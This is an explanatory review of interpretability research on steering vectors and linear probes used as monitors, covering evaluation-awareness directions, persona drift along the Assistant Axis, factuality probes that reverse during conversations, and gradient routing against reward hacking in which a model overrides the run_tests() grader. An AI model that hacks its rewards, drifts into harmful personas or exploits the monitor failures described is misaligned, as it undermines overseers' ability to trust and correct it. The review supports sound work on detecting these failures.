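Most of the datasets consist of questions that a language model wrote about personality, politics, ethics and potentially dangerous attitudes. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Like Panickssery and colleagues, the researchers computed a difference in mean activations at the answer letter. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now old.

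To measure how well a vector steered, they compared the scores that the model gave the two answers as possible next tokens:

$$m(\lambda) = \text{score}(y_+) - \text{score}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and λ is the multiple of the vector they added to the activation. They measured *m* at seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. If the slope is 2, adding the vector once multiplies the odds of the behaviour's answer over the other answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

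Earlier work had mostly reported averages. When Tan and colleagues fitted a line to each question separately, the slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

A figure near half can arise because the vector does almost nothing, so that small random changes send about half the questions each way, or because it has a real effect whose direction depends on the question. The second explanation seems to hold for some datasets, where the slopes formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. One dataset with two clusters was myopic-reward, which tests the same preference for immediate reward as the myopia vector in the cake example.

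The answer format accounts for part of the variation between questions in how well steering works. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that the behaviour's answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. Balancing removes any constant difference between A and B from the average vector, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters. Steering worked better in one dataset about accepting a change of goals when the behaviour's answer was B, and in one about self-awareness when it was A. These format effects explained a large share of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

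To test the vector on new prompts, they added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put the sentence before the question or used it as the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. In two of the four tests, either the original or the new prompts encouraged the behaviour, and the others discouraged it. For example, the vector came from a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour, and the sentence before each new question discouraged it.

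When steering worked well on a dataset with the original prompts, it usually worked well with the changed ones too. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, and on average the vectors steered less well with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

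Tan and colleagues also recomputed the vectors under each prompt. The more an added sentence changed the model's unsteered answers, the lower the cosine between the old and new vectors tended to be, with rank correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. The change in answers was much less closely related to the old vector's steering effect as a fraction of the new vector's, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46. So the cosine between two vectors may be a poor guide to how much steering effect the old one has lost.

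### Seven prompt formats

If poor training prompts caused the unreliability, better ones should fix it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven formats for the training prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of the same kind. The original format appends an answer letter to each question. The others add an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five example questions with answers, or both, and some leave out the appended letter. The paper tested every vector on the same plain questions, regardless of training format.

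Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors from the same format, computed on different samples of a few hundred examples, had cosine similarities above 0.99. Part of the difference comes from the token position where the researchers recorded the activation. If the prompt had an appended letter, they recorded it at that letter, when the answer is already fixed, and otherwise just before the model would answer.

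Despite these angles, no format clearly steered best. All seven had a positive average effect, but they also moved 29% to 43% of the questions the wrong way, depending on the format.

The similar averages fit the earlier finding that many different vectors can have much the same steering effect, but two vectors with similar average effects can still steer different questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends these experiments, compares the formats in more detail. Across datasets, the effects of many pairs of formats had correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the format that used only example questions had negative correlations with many of the others. The thesis uses the same model and datasets as the paper, so it is not an independent replication.

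### Agreement among the training examples

Since the format made little difference to average performance, Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. Each training question *i* gives one difference vector, the activation with the behaviour's answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector *s* is the average of these differences, and the agreement score is their average cosine with *s*:

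$$\Delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Two made-up datasets with three questions each show what the score adds. They differ only in the last question.

| Question | Difference in dataset A | Cosine with *s* = (4, 0) | Difference in dataset B | Cosine with *s* = (2, 0) |
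|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.80 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 0.80 | (4, −3) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (4, 0) | 1.00 | (−2, 0) | −1.00 |
| Average | | 0.87 | | 0.20 |

Both steering vectors point along the first dimension, so their cosine similarity would be 1. But in dataset B the third question's difference points the other way, so adding *s* would push that question's activation away from the answer that shows the behaviour. This conflict is visible in the agreement score but not in the steering vector alone.

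The score is biased upward because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. Even *n* perpendicular differences of equal length would have an agreement of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.58 for three questions but 0.06 for the 250 that Braun and colleagues used, so their scores have little of this bias.

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The link with effect size is partly due to vector length. Conflicting differences cancel and leave a shorter average, as in dataset B, where *s* is half as long. Braun and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it, so a dataset with low agreement tended to get a weaker push. The link with wrong-way questions is better evidence, because a weaker push in the same direction should not usually reverse the effect.

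Agreement also depends on the format of the examples. In Braun's thesis, adding an instruction or example questions raised the agreement among the differences, but the resulting vectors did not steer the model better. Agreement probably rose because every pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, which added the same component to each difference. The agreement score is useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but a high score may only mean that the prompts are repetitive.

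The second predictor in these studies, *d′*, is more relevant to a gate. It is the absolute value of Cohen's *d* for the two groups' projections onto *s*, which measures the gap between the groups relative to their spread. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a *d′* of 3 to 0.98. Braun and colleagues found that the groups separated clearly for the behaviours that steered best and overlapped heavily for those that steered worst. So on these datasets, a difference in means that steers unreliably also tends to be poor at detecting the answer that matches the behaviour.

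It's unclear whether another direction would detect the poorly steerable behaviours. Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier, and both separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even in a dataset where steering worked badly. But he tested them on the same activations he had trained them on. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even when the labels are random. Testing on held-out questions would show whether the classifiers can detect the behaviour.

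### Why the best push depends on context

The wrong-way questions raise the possibility that the right direction for steering changes from one context to the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this possibility. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of next tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push *v* at activation *h*, this total changes by approximately

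$$\sigma_p(J_h v)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\text{Corr}_p(r,\,J_h v)$$

The vector *r* contains a 1 for each token associated with the concept and a 0 for every other token. $J_h$ is the Jacobian at *h*, so $J_hv$ lists how the push changes each token's score. Tokens count toward the standard deviations σ and the correlation in proportion to their current probabilities *p*.

The factor $\sigma_p(J_hv)$, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, is large when the push changes the relative scores of likely tokens, whether or not those tokens belong to the concept. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where *q* is the concept's current total probability. It is 0.5 when *q* is one half but about 0.03 when *q* is 0.001, so the same push has little effect where the context makes the concept unlikely. The correlation, called alignment, is positive if the push raises the concept's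 tokens relative to the alternatives and negative if it lowers them.

Shafran and Geva used difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. This suppression is a plausible explanation for the questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect, although Shafran and Geva did not test the datasets containing those questions.

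Alignment can change within a sentence. In one prompt, Box A was blue, Box B was green, and the model had to give Box A's colour. The vector for green had an alignment of 0.88 with the answer "green" at the earlier word "green", but only 0.14 at the last position. The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word, even though capacity was more than three times as large at the last position.

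Shafran and Geva then calculated the best-aligned direction for each concept separately in each of eight neutral contexts. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had an average cosine below 0.2. When applied in another context, a direction generally achieved only 10% to 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

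These percentages probably overstate the loss for an ordinary steering vector. A direction calculated from a single context fits that context's peculiarities, while a difference in means averages over many contexts. The result still shows that no fixed vector is close to the best vector for every context.

Detecting a concept with a projection, unlike pushing activations to produce it, does not involve the Jacobian. Suppose a concept always adds 1 to the first component of a three-dimensional activation. Later layers turn the second component into words associated with the concept in one context, and the third component in another. The best directions to push are then (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular, but a detector along (1, 0, 0) works in both contexts.

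The study's probe results support this distinction. Probes trained separately for each concept and layer had a median detection accuracy of 93.8%. Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. These steered much better, with median improvements of 17% to 118% depending on the model, but their detection accuracy was 90.4%. They made about 50% more errors, so the excluded directions contained some information that helped detection but did little for steering. The detection task compared passages written to express a concept with neutral ones, so vocabulary may have made it easy, as in AxBench.

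### Detectors from different wordings

A detector can still depend on the developer's choice of training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute such a direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, placed them around identical task texts, and computed a direction from each of the 36 pairings in ten small models.

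Changing the tasks but keeping the framings gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9995. Changing the framings gave an average cosine of 0.37, though some of the directions compared had one framing in common. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation to a part that all the directions share, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with no framing in common.

The remaining variation comes almost entirely from the choice of framings, so averaging over several framings should improve the direction, while adding more tasks within a single framing would not. By the same measure, a direction averaged over all 36 combinations would be about 70% shared.

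Noël's results also show that agreement within one format can be misleading. The direction from a single pair of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the final direction, because the task text was identical in both prompts and cancelled out, leaving the contrast between framings. On another researcher's examples, where the texts themselves varied, a single pair reached only 0.138.

The choice of framing affected whether awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts and correlated the scores with model size across four versions of Qwen 2.5. When Noël kept the test framing fixed and varied the framing for ordinary use, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Four models are very few, but each framing's trend was similar when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the prompts.

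The score, a standard one in this area, would be a lenient test for a gate. It is computed at the layer whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUC of 0.2 counts the same as 0.8, whereas a gate needs a layer and a sign fixed in advance. The test prompts are also easy to tell apart by style, because one group is synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other is real user requests. Noël found that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of published scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that wording changes the direction, but it does not establish how well any of these directions detects evaluation awareness.

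### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Some behaviours may be broad enough to keep one direction through such changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described persona vectors, directions for character traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) say this work showed that linear directions can control such traits and that training can move a model's character along them. They used a similar method to study whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

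They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, and another model judged whether the 1,200 replies fitted the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the suitable replies. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the model's default replies minus the average for roles that it had fully adopted:

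$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mu_{\text{role }j}$$

where *R* is the number of such roles. This method averages over many questions, characters and system prompts, so a quirk of any one of them has little influence on the result.

Lu and colleagues also found a similar direction without using the default replies. They calculated the main axis of variation among the roles, which had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at each model's middle layer. The default replies lay near one extreme of this main axis but well inside the range on the other axes. The order of the roles along the main axis was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, so the axis is unlikely to reflect an accident of one model's training.

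Lu and colleagues report that movement away from the Assistant end predicts persona drift, in which a model behaves in harmful or bizarre ways unlike its usual character. In one conversation, Llama moved steadily away while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along the axis mitigated this. Lu and colleagues computed the axis from roles the model was explicitly instructed to play, but drift occurred without such instructions, so the direction also applied in a new kind of context.

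The projection is more useful as a monitor if it distinguishes between replies to the same prompt. A correlation across many prompts can be high even when the projection doesn't do this, as these invented scores show.

| Prompt | Distance from the Assistant end in three replies | Harmfulness of the same replies |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help with code | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Emotional disclosure | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 8 |

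The correlation is 0.95 across all six replies but zero within each prompt. A monitor using this projection could identify risky types of conversation, but not the worst reply to a given prompt. A classifier given only the prompt might do as well.

For the Assistant Axis, at least part of the relationship between projection and behaviour must come from differences between prompts. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models in their default persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings caused them to drift from it. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from variation among replies by sampling many replies to one prompt and correlating projection with behaviour among them. A correlation between projection onto a persona vector and later behaviour needs the same check.

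The axis also doesn't simply measure harmfulness. Pushing a model slightly away from the Assistant end made it adopt assigned roles more fully, while a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The strength at which this change occurred depended on the model. Lu and colleagues averaged projections over each turn in the conversation with the distressed user, so that conversation provides no evidence about single tokens.

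### Behaviours that suit one direction

One direction is most likely to be adequate for a behaviour that changes activations in a similar way on every question, and by a large amount compared with the ordinary variation between texts. A general departure from the Assistant persona seems to be such a behaviour, at least when averaged over a whole turn. A preference for immediate reward looks like a poor candidate, because the same vector increases it on some questions and decreases it on others. Tan and colleagues suggest that some unsteerable behaviours may be several behaviours that the model represents separately. If so, one vector would average over them, and splitting the dataset might work better than enlarging it.

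A behaviour's direction should also still detect it when the text is reworded. To check this, a developer should compute a separate version of the direction from each of several formats, then test every version on labelled text in a format that none of them used. Agreement within one format can't establish that the direction works in others. If the versions point in different directions but all detect the behaviour well, any of them may be usable. If each version works only in its own format, the behaviour has no adequate fixed direction.

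Steering also requires that the context already make the behaviour reasonably likely and that later layers respond to the intervention in a similar way each time. Monitoring requires neither, but its scores must keep their meaning as the context grows. A direction that works on single questions can still reverse during a conversation.

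## Factuality: a direction that can reverse during a conversation

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes were applied to isolated answers. A monitor in use would mostly score answers that follow many earlier messages, and those messages can change what a score means. In the Google DeepMind study *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction through whole conversations in the open model Gemma 3 27B. On questions about the topic of a conversation, factual answers sometimes came to score as non-factual, and non-factual answers as factual.

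### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite them so that the opposite answer became correct. This balanced the answers, so a probe could not do well just by favouring "No". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. The generic questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", covered basic science and the model's identity. Each conversation also had its own set of questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

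The researchers gave the model every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activation at the answer token. This let them measure the activation even for the answer the model would not have chosen. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and tested it on the rest.

If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin over a set of questions is

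$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the non-factual one. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the probe mostly ranks them backwards. Here are made-up scores for two questions, before and after some conversation:

| Question | When | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
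|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Is the Sun larger than the Earth? | Before | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | After | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Is the Sun larger than the Earth? | After | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The margin falls from 6 to −1, although only the question about sound has reversed. Like the AUC, the margin does not depend on the threshold. After the conversation, both answers about the Sun score above zero, so a probe with its cut-off at zero would classify the false one as true, even though the true one still scores higher.

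### Opposite day

The simplest test had three exchanges. In the first, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the scripted reply agreed by saying that it was *not* opposite day. The other two were example questions with false answers, one of which was that the Earth is a million times larger than the Sun.

Before these messages, the probe separated the two kinds of answer cleanly on held-out science questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples, so false answers scored as factual. A direction for ethics, computed from ethical questions in the same way, also reversed.

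Gemma's answers also changed, as the user had asked, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned which answer the model treats as correct behaviour. In ordinary use that is nearly always the factual answer, so the training examples could not distinguish correct behaviour from factuality.

To fix this, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the factual labels, so a direction that followed the expected answer would get half of the examples wrong. They used the resulting, more robust direction in the main conversation experiments.

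### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from previously published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues chose the second partly because the answers to its questions are less disputed. They replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, and asked the test questions at different points.

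In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative despite the opposite-day training. The original probe, without that training, gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of Gemma's own answers that were correct.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
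|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly. The probe tended to score those wrong answers as the factual ones, so a monitor using it would have approved wrong answers.

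A poor choice of layer can't easily explain the reversal. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe worked on generic questions inside the test conversations, which favours layers where the direction stays stable. When they repeated the analysis at other layers, the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, where the probe could first detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers.

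Centring would not fix the direction either, because subtracting a mean shifts both answers' scores by the same amount and leaves the margin between them unchanged. Changing the probe's sign would fix it for chakras but make it wrong for science questions.

### Replays, arguments and stories

The reversal could have been caused by replaying a text that Gemma did not write, so Lampinen and colleagues also held the conversation about consciousness live with Gemma. They repeated the user's messages as closely as Gemma's replies allowed, and the reversal occurred again on the topic questions.

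They then replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which part Gemma was playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, presented as a story the user had requested, barely moved them. A story about a conscious model named Gemma moved them somewhat more. The subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

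The shift can also partly reverse within a single exchange. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model it was being evaluated and asking it to report any problems with its replies, followed by a scripted reply that criticised the earlier ones. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions fell, even though Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly, so the margin can move without much change in the model's answers.

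The evidence from other models is more limited. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but its accuracy on the consciousness questions was 52.2% even without a conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues computed a separate direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Without a conversation, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "Yes" less likely for questions about chakras. It kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation, so a developer who had tested only that conversation would have thought the vector safe to reuse. The result provides little evidence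 about what the main factuality direction does, because that direction comes from a different token.

### A role, a belief or a faulty probe

Lampinen and colleagues lean towards role-play as the explanation, meaning that the direction tracks the answer that suits the part the model is currently playing. This fits the way the scores changed with the speaker in the argument, and the weak effect of stories, which don't give the model a part in the events. It also fits the similarity between replayed and live conversations.

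*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports similar evidence from a different kind of experiment. Tran trained a probe on whether a model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged after a follow-up message. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 80 distinct questions wrongly after the user asked again, and the probe's score for the answer rose on 79 of them. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. But the score fell when the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so it still depended partly on correctness. The pattern did not hold on held-out questions for four of the six models.

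Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model represents as true. Some of this would be reasonable, since earlier sentences can make a later one more or less likely to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested truth probes on pairs of a premise and a following statement, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The probes responded to relevant premises, but often also to unrelated ones. Moving a premise's activation along the truth direction tended to change the score of the following statement too, so a shift along such a direction may affect the model's later inferences.

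If a role had changed the model's beliefs, we would expect the model to defend the new claims and reason from them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with historical characters such as Darwin, using claims that people of the period accepted but that are false today. They scaled probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

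Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them in 14% of cases when a user challenged it. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested.

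Prompting the model to play a character also changed what it said but had little effect on its truth scores, so playing a role does not always reverse a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues used a system prompt or a list of biographical facts, not a long conversation, which may explain why they saw no reversal. Lampinen and colleagues did not run the challenge or reasoning tests, so their results can't show how deep the change went, although a belief that changes whenever the speaker changes is not much like a belief in the ordinary sense.

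It's also possible that the probe never measured truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised this objection to two well-known methods for reading a model's beliefs. Both methods failed on negated sentences. According to Schouten and colleagues' summary of the argument, a probe may instead detect another property that correlates with truth in its training data, such as whether people commonly believe a sentence. High accuracy on similar sentences can't rule this out, because such a property would predict the same labels.

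Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that probes fail on negation because truth occupies two dimensions. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic *i* as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The other direction, $t_P$, does the same in affirmative sentences but points from true to false in negated ones.

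The formula shows how a probe can fail. A difference in means computed only from affirmative sentences points along $t_G+t_P$. On negated sentences, the gap between true and false scores along that direction is

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the gap between true and false negated statements is zero, so the probe can't separate them. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, which separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 in Llama 3 8B.

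Opposite day fits the same formula if *p* is +1 on ordinary days and −1 on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues' remedy then works like adding negated sentences to the training data. But it removes only the component that the added examples expose. A conversation could introduce another component with its own sign, and the new direction would not be protected against it.

### A probe trained against the confounders

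Bürger returned to the problem with von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which cites the conversation study. They gave three models 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 short answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant, regardless of what the persona would believe.

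In the easier test, true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and false ones followed the persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, true and false answers both followed the persona's prompt. In three further tests, truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it: the answer's likelihood, the persona's beliefs, or compliance with an instruction. In the compliance test, the correct sum was in the wrong kind of brackets.

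One of the eight earlier probes comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026). It reads the model's activation while the model answers that question about its previous reply. The table gives AUCs for five probes on Gemma 3 27B, the model from the conversation study.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
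| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The probe trained on instructions did best on the easier test but ranked most answers backwards on the harder one. It had probably learned to detect something closer to obedience than to truth, which would explain the backwards rankings, since a persona who lies on request is being obedient.

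The last row is the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its forced-opposite questions come with an instruction to give the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts, much as in the opposite-day remedy. With these questions added, the probe's AUC stayed at or above 0.900 in both persona tests on all three models. The AUC was lower for some individual personas. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it was 0.693 on Gemma 3 in the harder test.

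This is good evidence that some reversals come from poor training data, and that one fixed direction can still work when a system prompt sets a role. It doesn't show that the direction would still work in a long conversation, which von Klinski and colleagues leave to future work. Their probe also uses activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, rather than at the "Yes" or "No". On Llama 3.3 70B, moving an older probe from the statement's last token to that marker raised its AUC in the easier test from 0.628 to 0.900.

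Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help separate the explanations. If the probe still ranked the answers correctly, the earlier direction was probably contaminated. If it also reversed, a change of role or belief would become more likely. The challenge and reasoning tests of Sturgeon and colleagues could then help distinguish a change of role from a change of belief.

For now, a faulty probe best explains the opposite-day result, since the original training data could not be used to distinguish truth from the expected answer. Role-play seems to best explain the rapid swings in the argument. It fits the partial recovery after the late correction less well, unless the model had only partly left the role.

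### Checking the topic under discussion

Whichever side of this debate is right, a monitor's direction can pass a check on generic questions and still fail on the topic under discussion, even if the developer runs the check inside the same conversation. Suppose a test set has 95 generic questions and five about chakras. If the probe ranks 90 of the generic pairs correctly and reverses all five chakra pairs, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

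Testing a direction without any conversation is an even weaker check. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, one of the methods that Levinstein and Herrmann criticised. It looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for opposite answers. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, many of the directions from those runs did worse than chance on the generic questions too.

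A probe that passes several known tests may still be unreliable. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 in all three tests that set truth against a confounder, but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona's prompt. Cooney also found that activation probes were much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

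A better check would use questions about the topic itself, with known answers, at several points in the conversation. The developer can append each question to a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't influence one another. The developer should score both the true and the false answer to each question, because if both scores shift together, the margin between them stays the same but a fixed threshold could still misclassify them. Some of the conversations should push the model towards false claims, because a direction that holds in a neutral discussion of chakras may reverse once the model starts promoting belief in them.

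Disputed topics such as machine consciousness have no agreed correct answers to check a probe against. A developer could still score the same question and answer with and without the preceding conversation. A large change in the score would be a reason to stop relying on the probe for that topic and check the claim by other means, although it would not show which score was right.

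## Reward hacking: a direction used to sort training samples

When a developer uses a direction to choose training data, the direction's errors change what the model learns, whereas a monitor that misclassifies one answer about chakras makes only one mistake. Researchers have tried using directions to sort training data for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a model learning to write code might rewrite the tests that grade it instead of solving the problem.

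Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Penalising every solution that a detector flags as a hack would also reward the model for hacks that the detector misses. Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, controls which part of the model learns from each sample and leaves the reward unchanged.

### How gradient routing works

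For each training sample, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every weight in the model to raise the reward. Gradient routing blocks part of it. If *a* is an activation and *m* is a mask of zeros and ones, the model uses

$$a' = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. Since *a′* always equals *a*, the mask has no immediate effect on the model's output. It only restricts learning to the weights that feed the unblocked components. Developers can send the gradients from hacks to a "quarantine" part of the model and delete that part after training.

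The method doesn't need a label for every hack. Once the quarantine starts to learn the behaviour, it also contributes to the model's output on unlabelled hacks, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. This effect, called absorption, allowed gradient routing to work in language models even when 40–50% of the unwanted examples had no label.

If a clean solution is sent to the quarantine by mistake, deleting the quarantine may also delete the skill learned from it. A vector used for sorting would therefore need high precision, but modest recall could be enough. This requirement is an inference from the write-up of the experiment described next, which notes that earlier work varied the share of missing labels but never the share of false ones.

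### The vampire vector

The experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, tested whether a vector could replace the labels. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and programming problems with a loophole. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which a solution could replace by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the name but did not tell the model that it could replace the function.

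The author computed the vector by averaging the differences in activations between a cheating and a clean solution to each of about 20 problems. During training, the author used the vector to choose which samples would update a quarantine adapter, a small set of extra weights that was removed before testing. The table shows how often the model hacked in those tests.

| Direction used for sorting | Hack rate after removing the quarantine |
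|---|---|
| Hack minus clean solution | 0.000 |
| Vampires minus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

A vector about vampires and werewolves could be used to identify cheating, an unrelated concept, because of a shortcut in the set-up. To cut the training time from over 40 hours to five, the author added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of 32 solutions for the first 30 steps. The model wrote the other solutions itself, so any direction that distinguished the added text from the model's own would also separate most hacks from clean solutions.

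Suppose the first component of the activation represents hacking and the second represents the source of the text. The model's own clean solutions are at (0, 0) and the added hacks are at (1, 5). A vampire vector of (0, 0.3) has no hacking component, yet it scores the clean solutions at 0 and the added hacks at 1.5. If the model writes its own hacks, they are at (1, 0), and the vector scores both groups at 0.

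The vampire vector is a placebo, computed in the same way as the reward-hacking vector but from an unrelated contrast. It is a stricter control than a random vector because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector computed from real text tends to point in the directions with the most variation. It is therefore more likely to overlap with the largest difference in the data, such as who wrote the solution.

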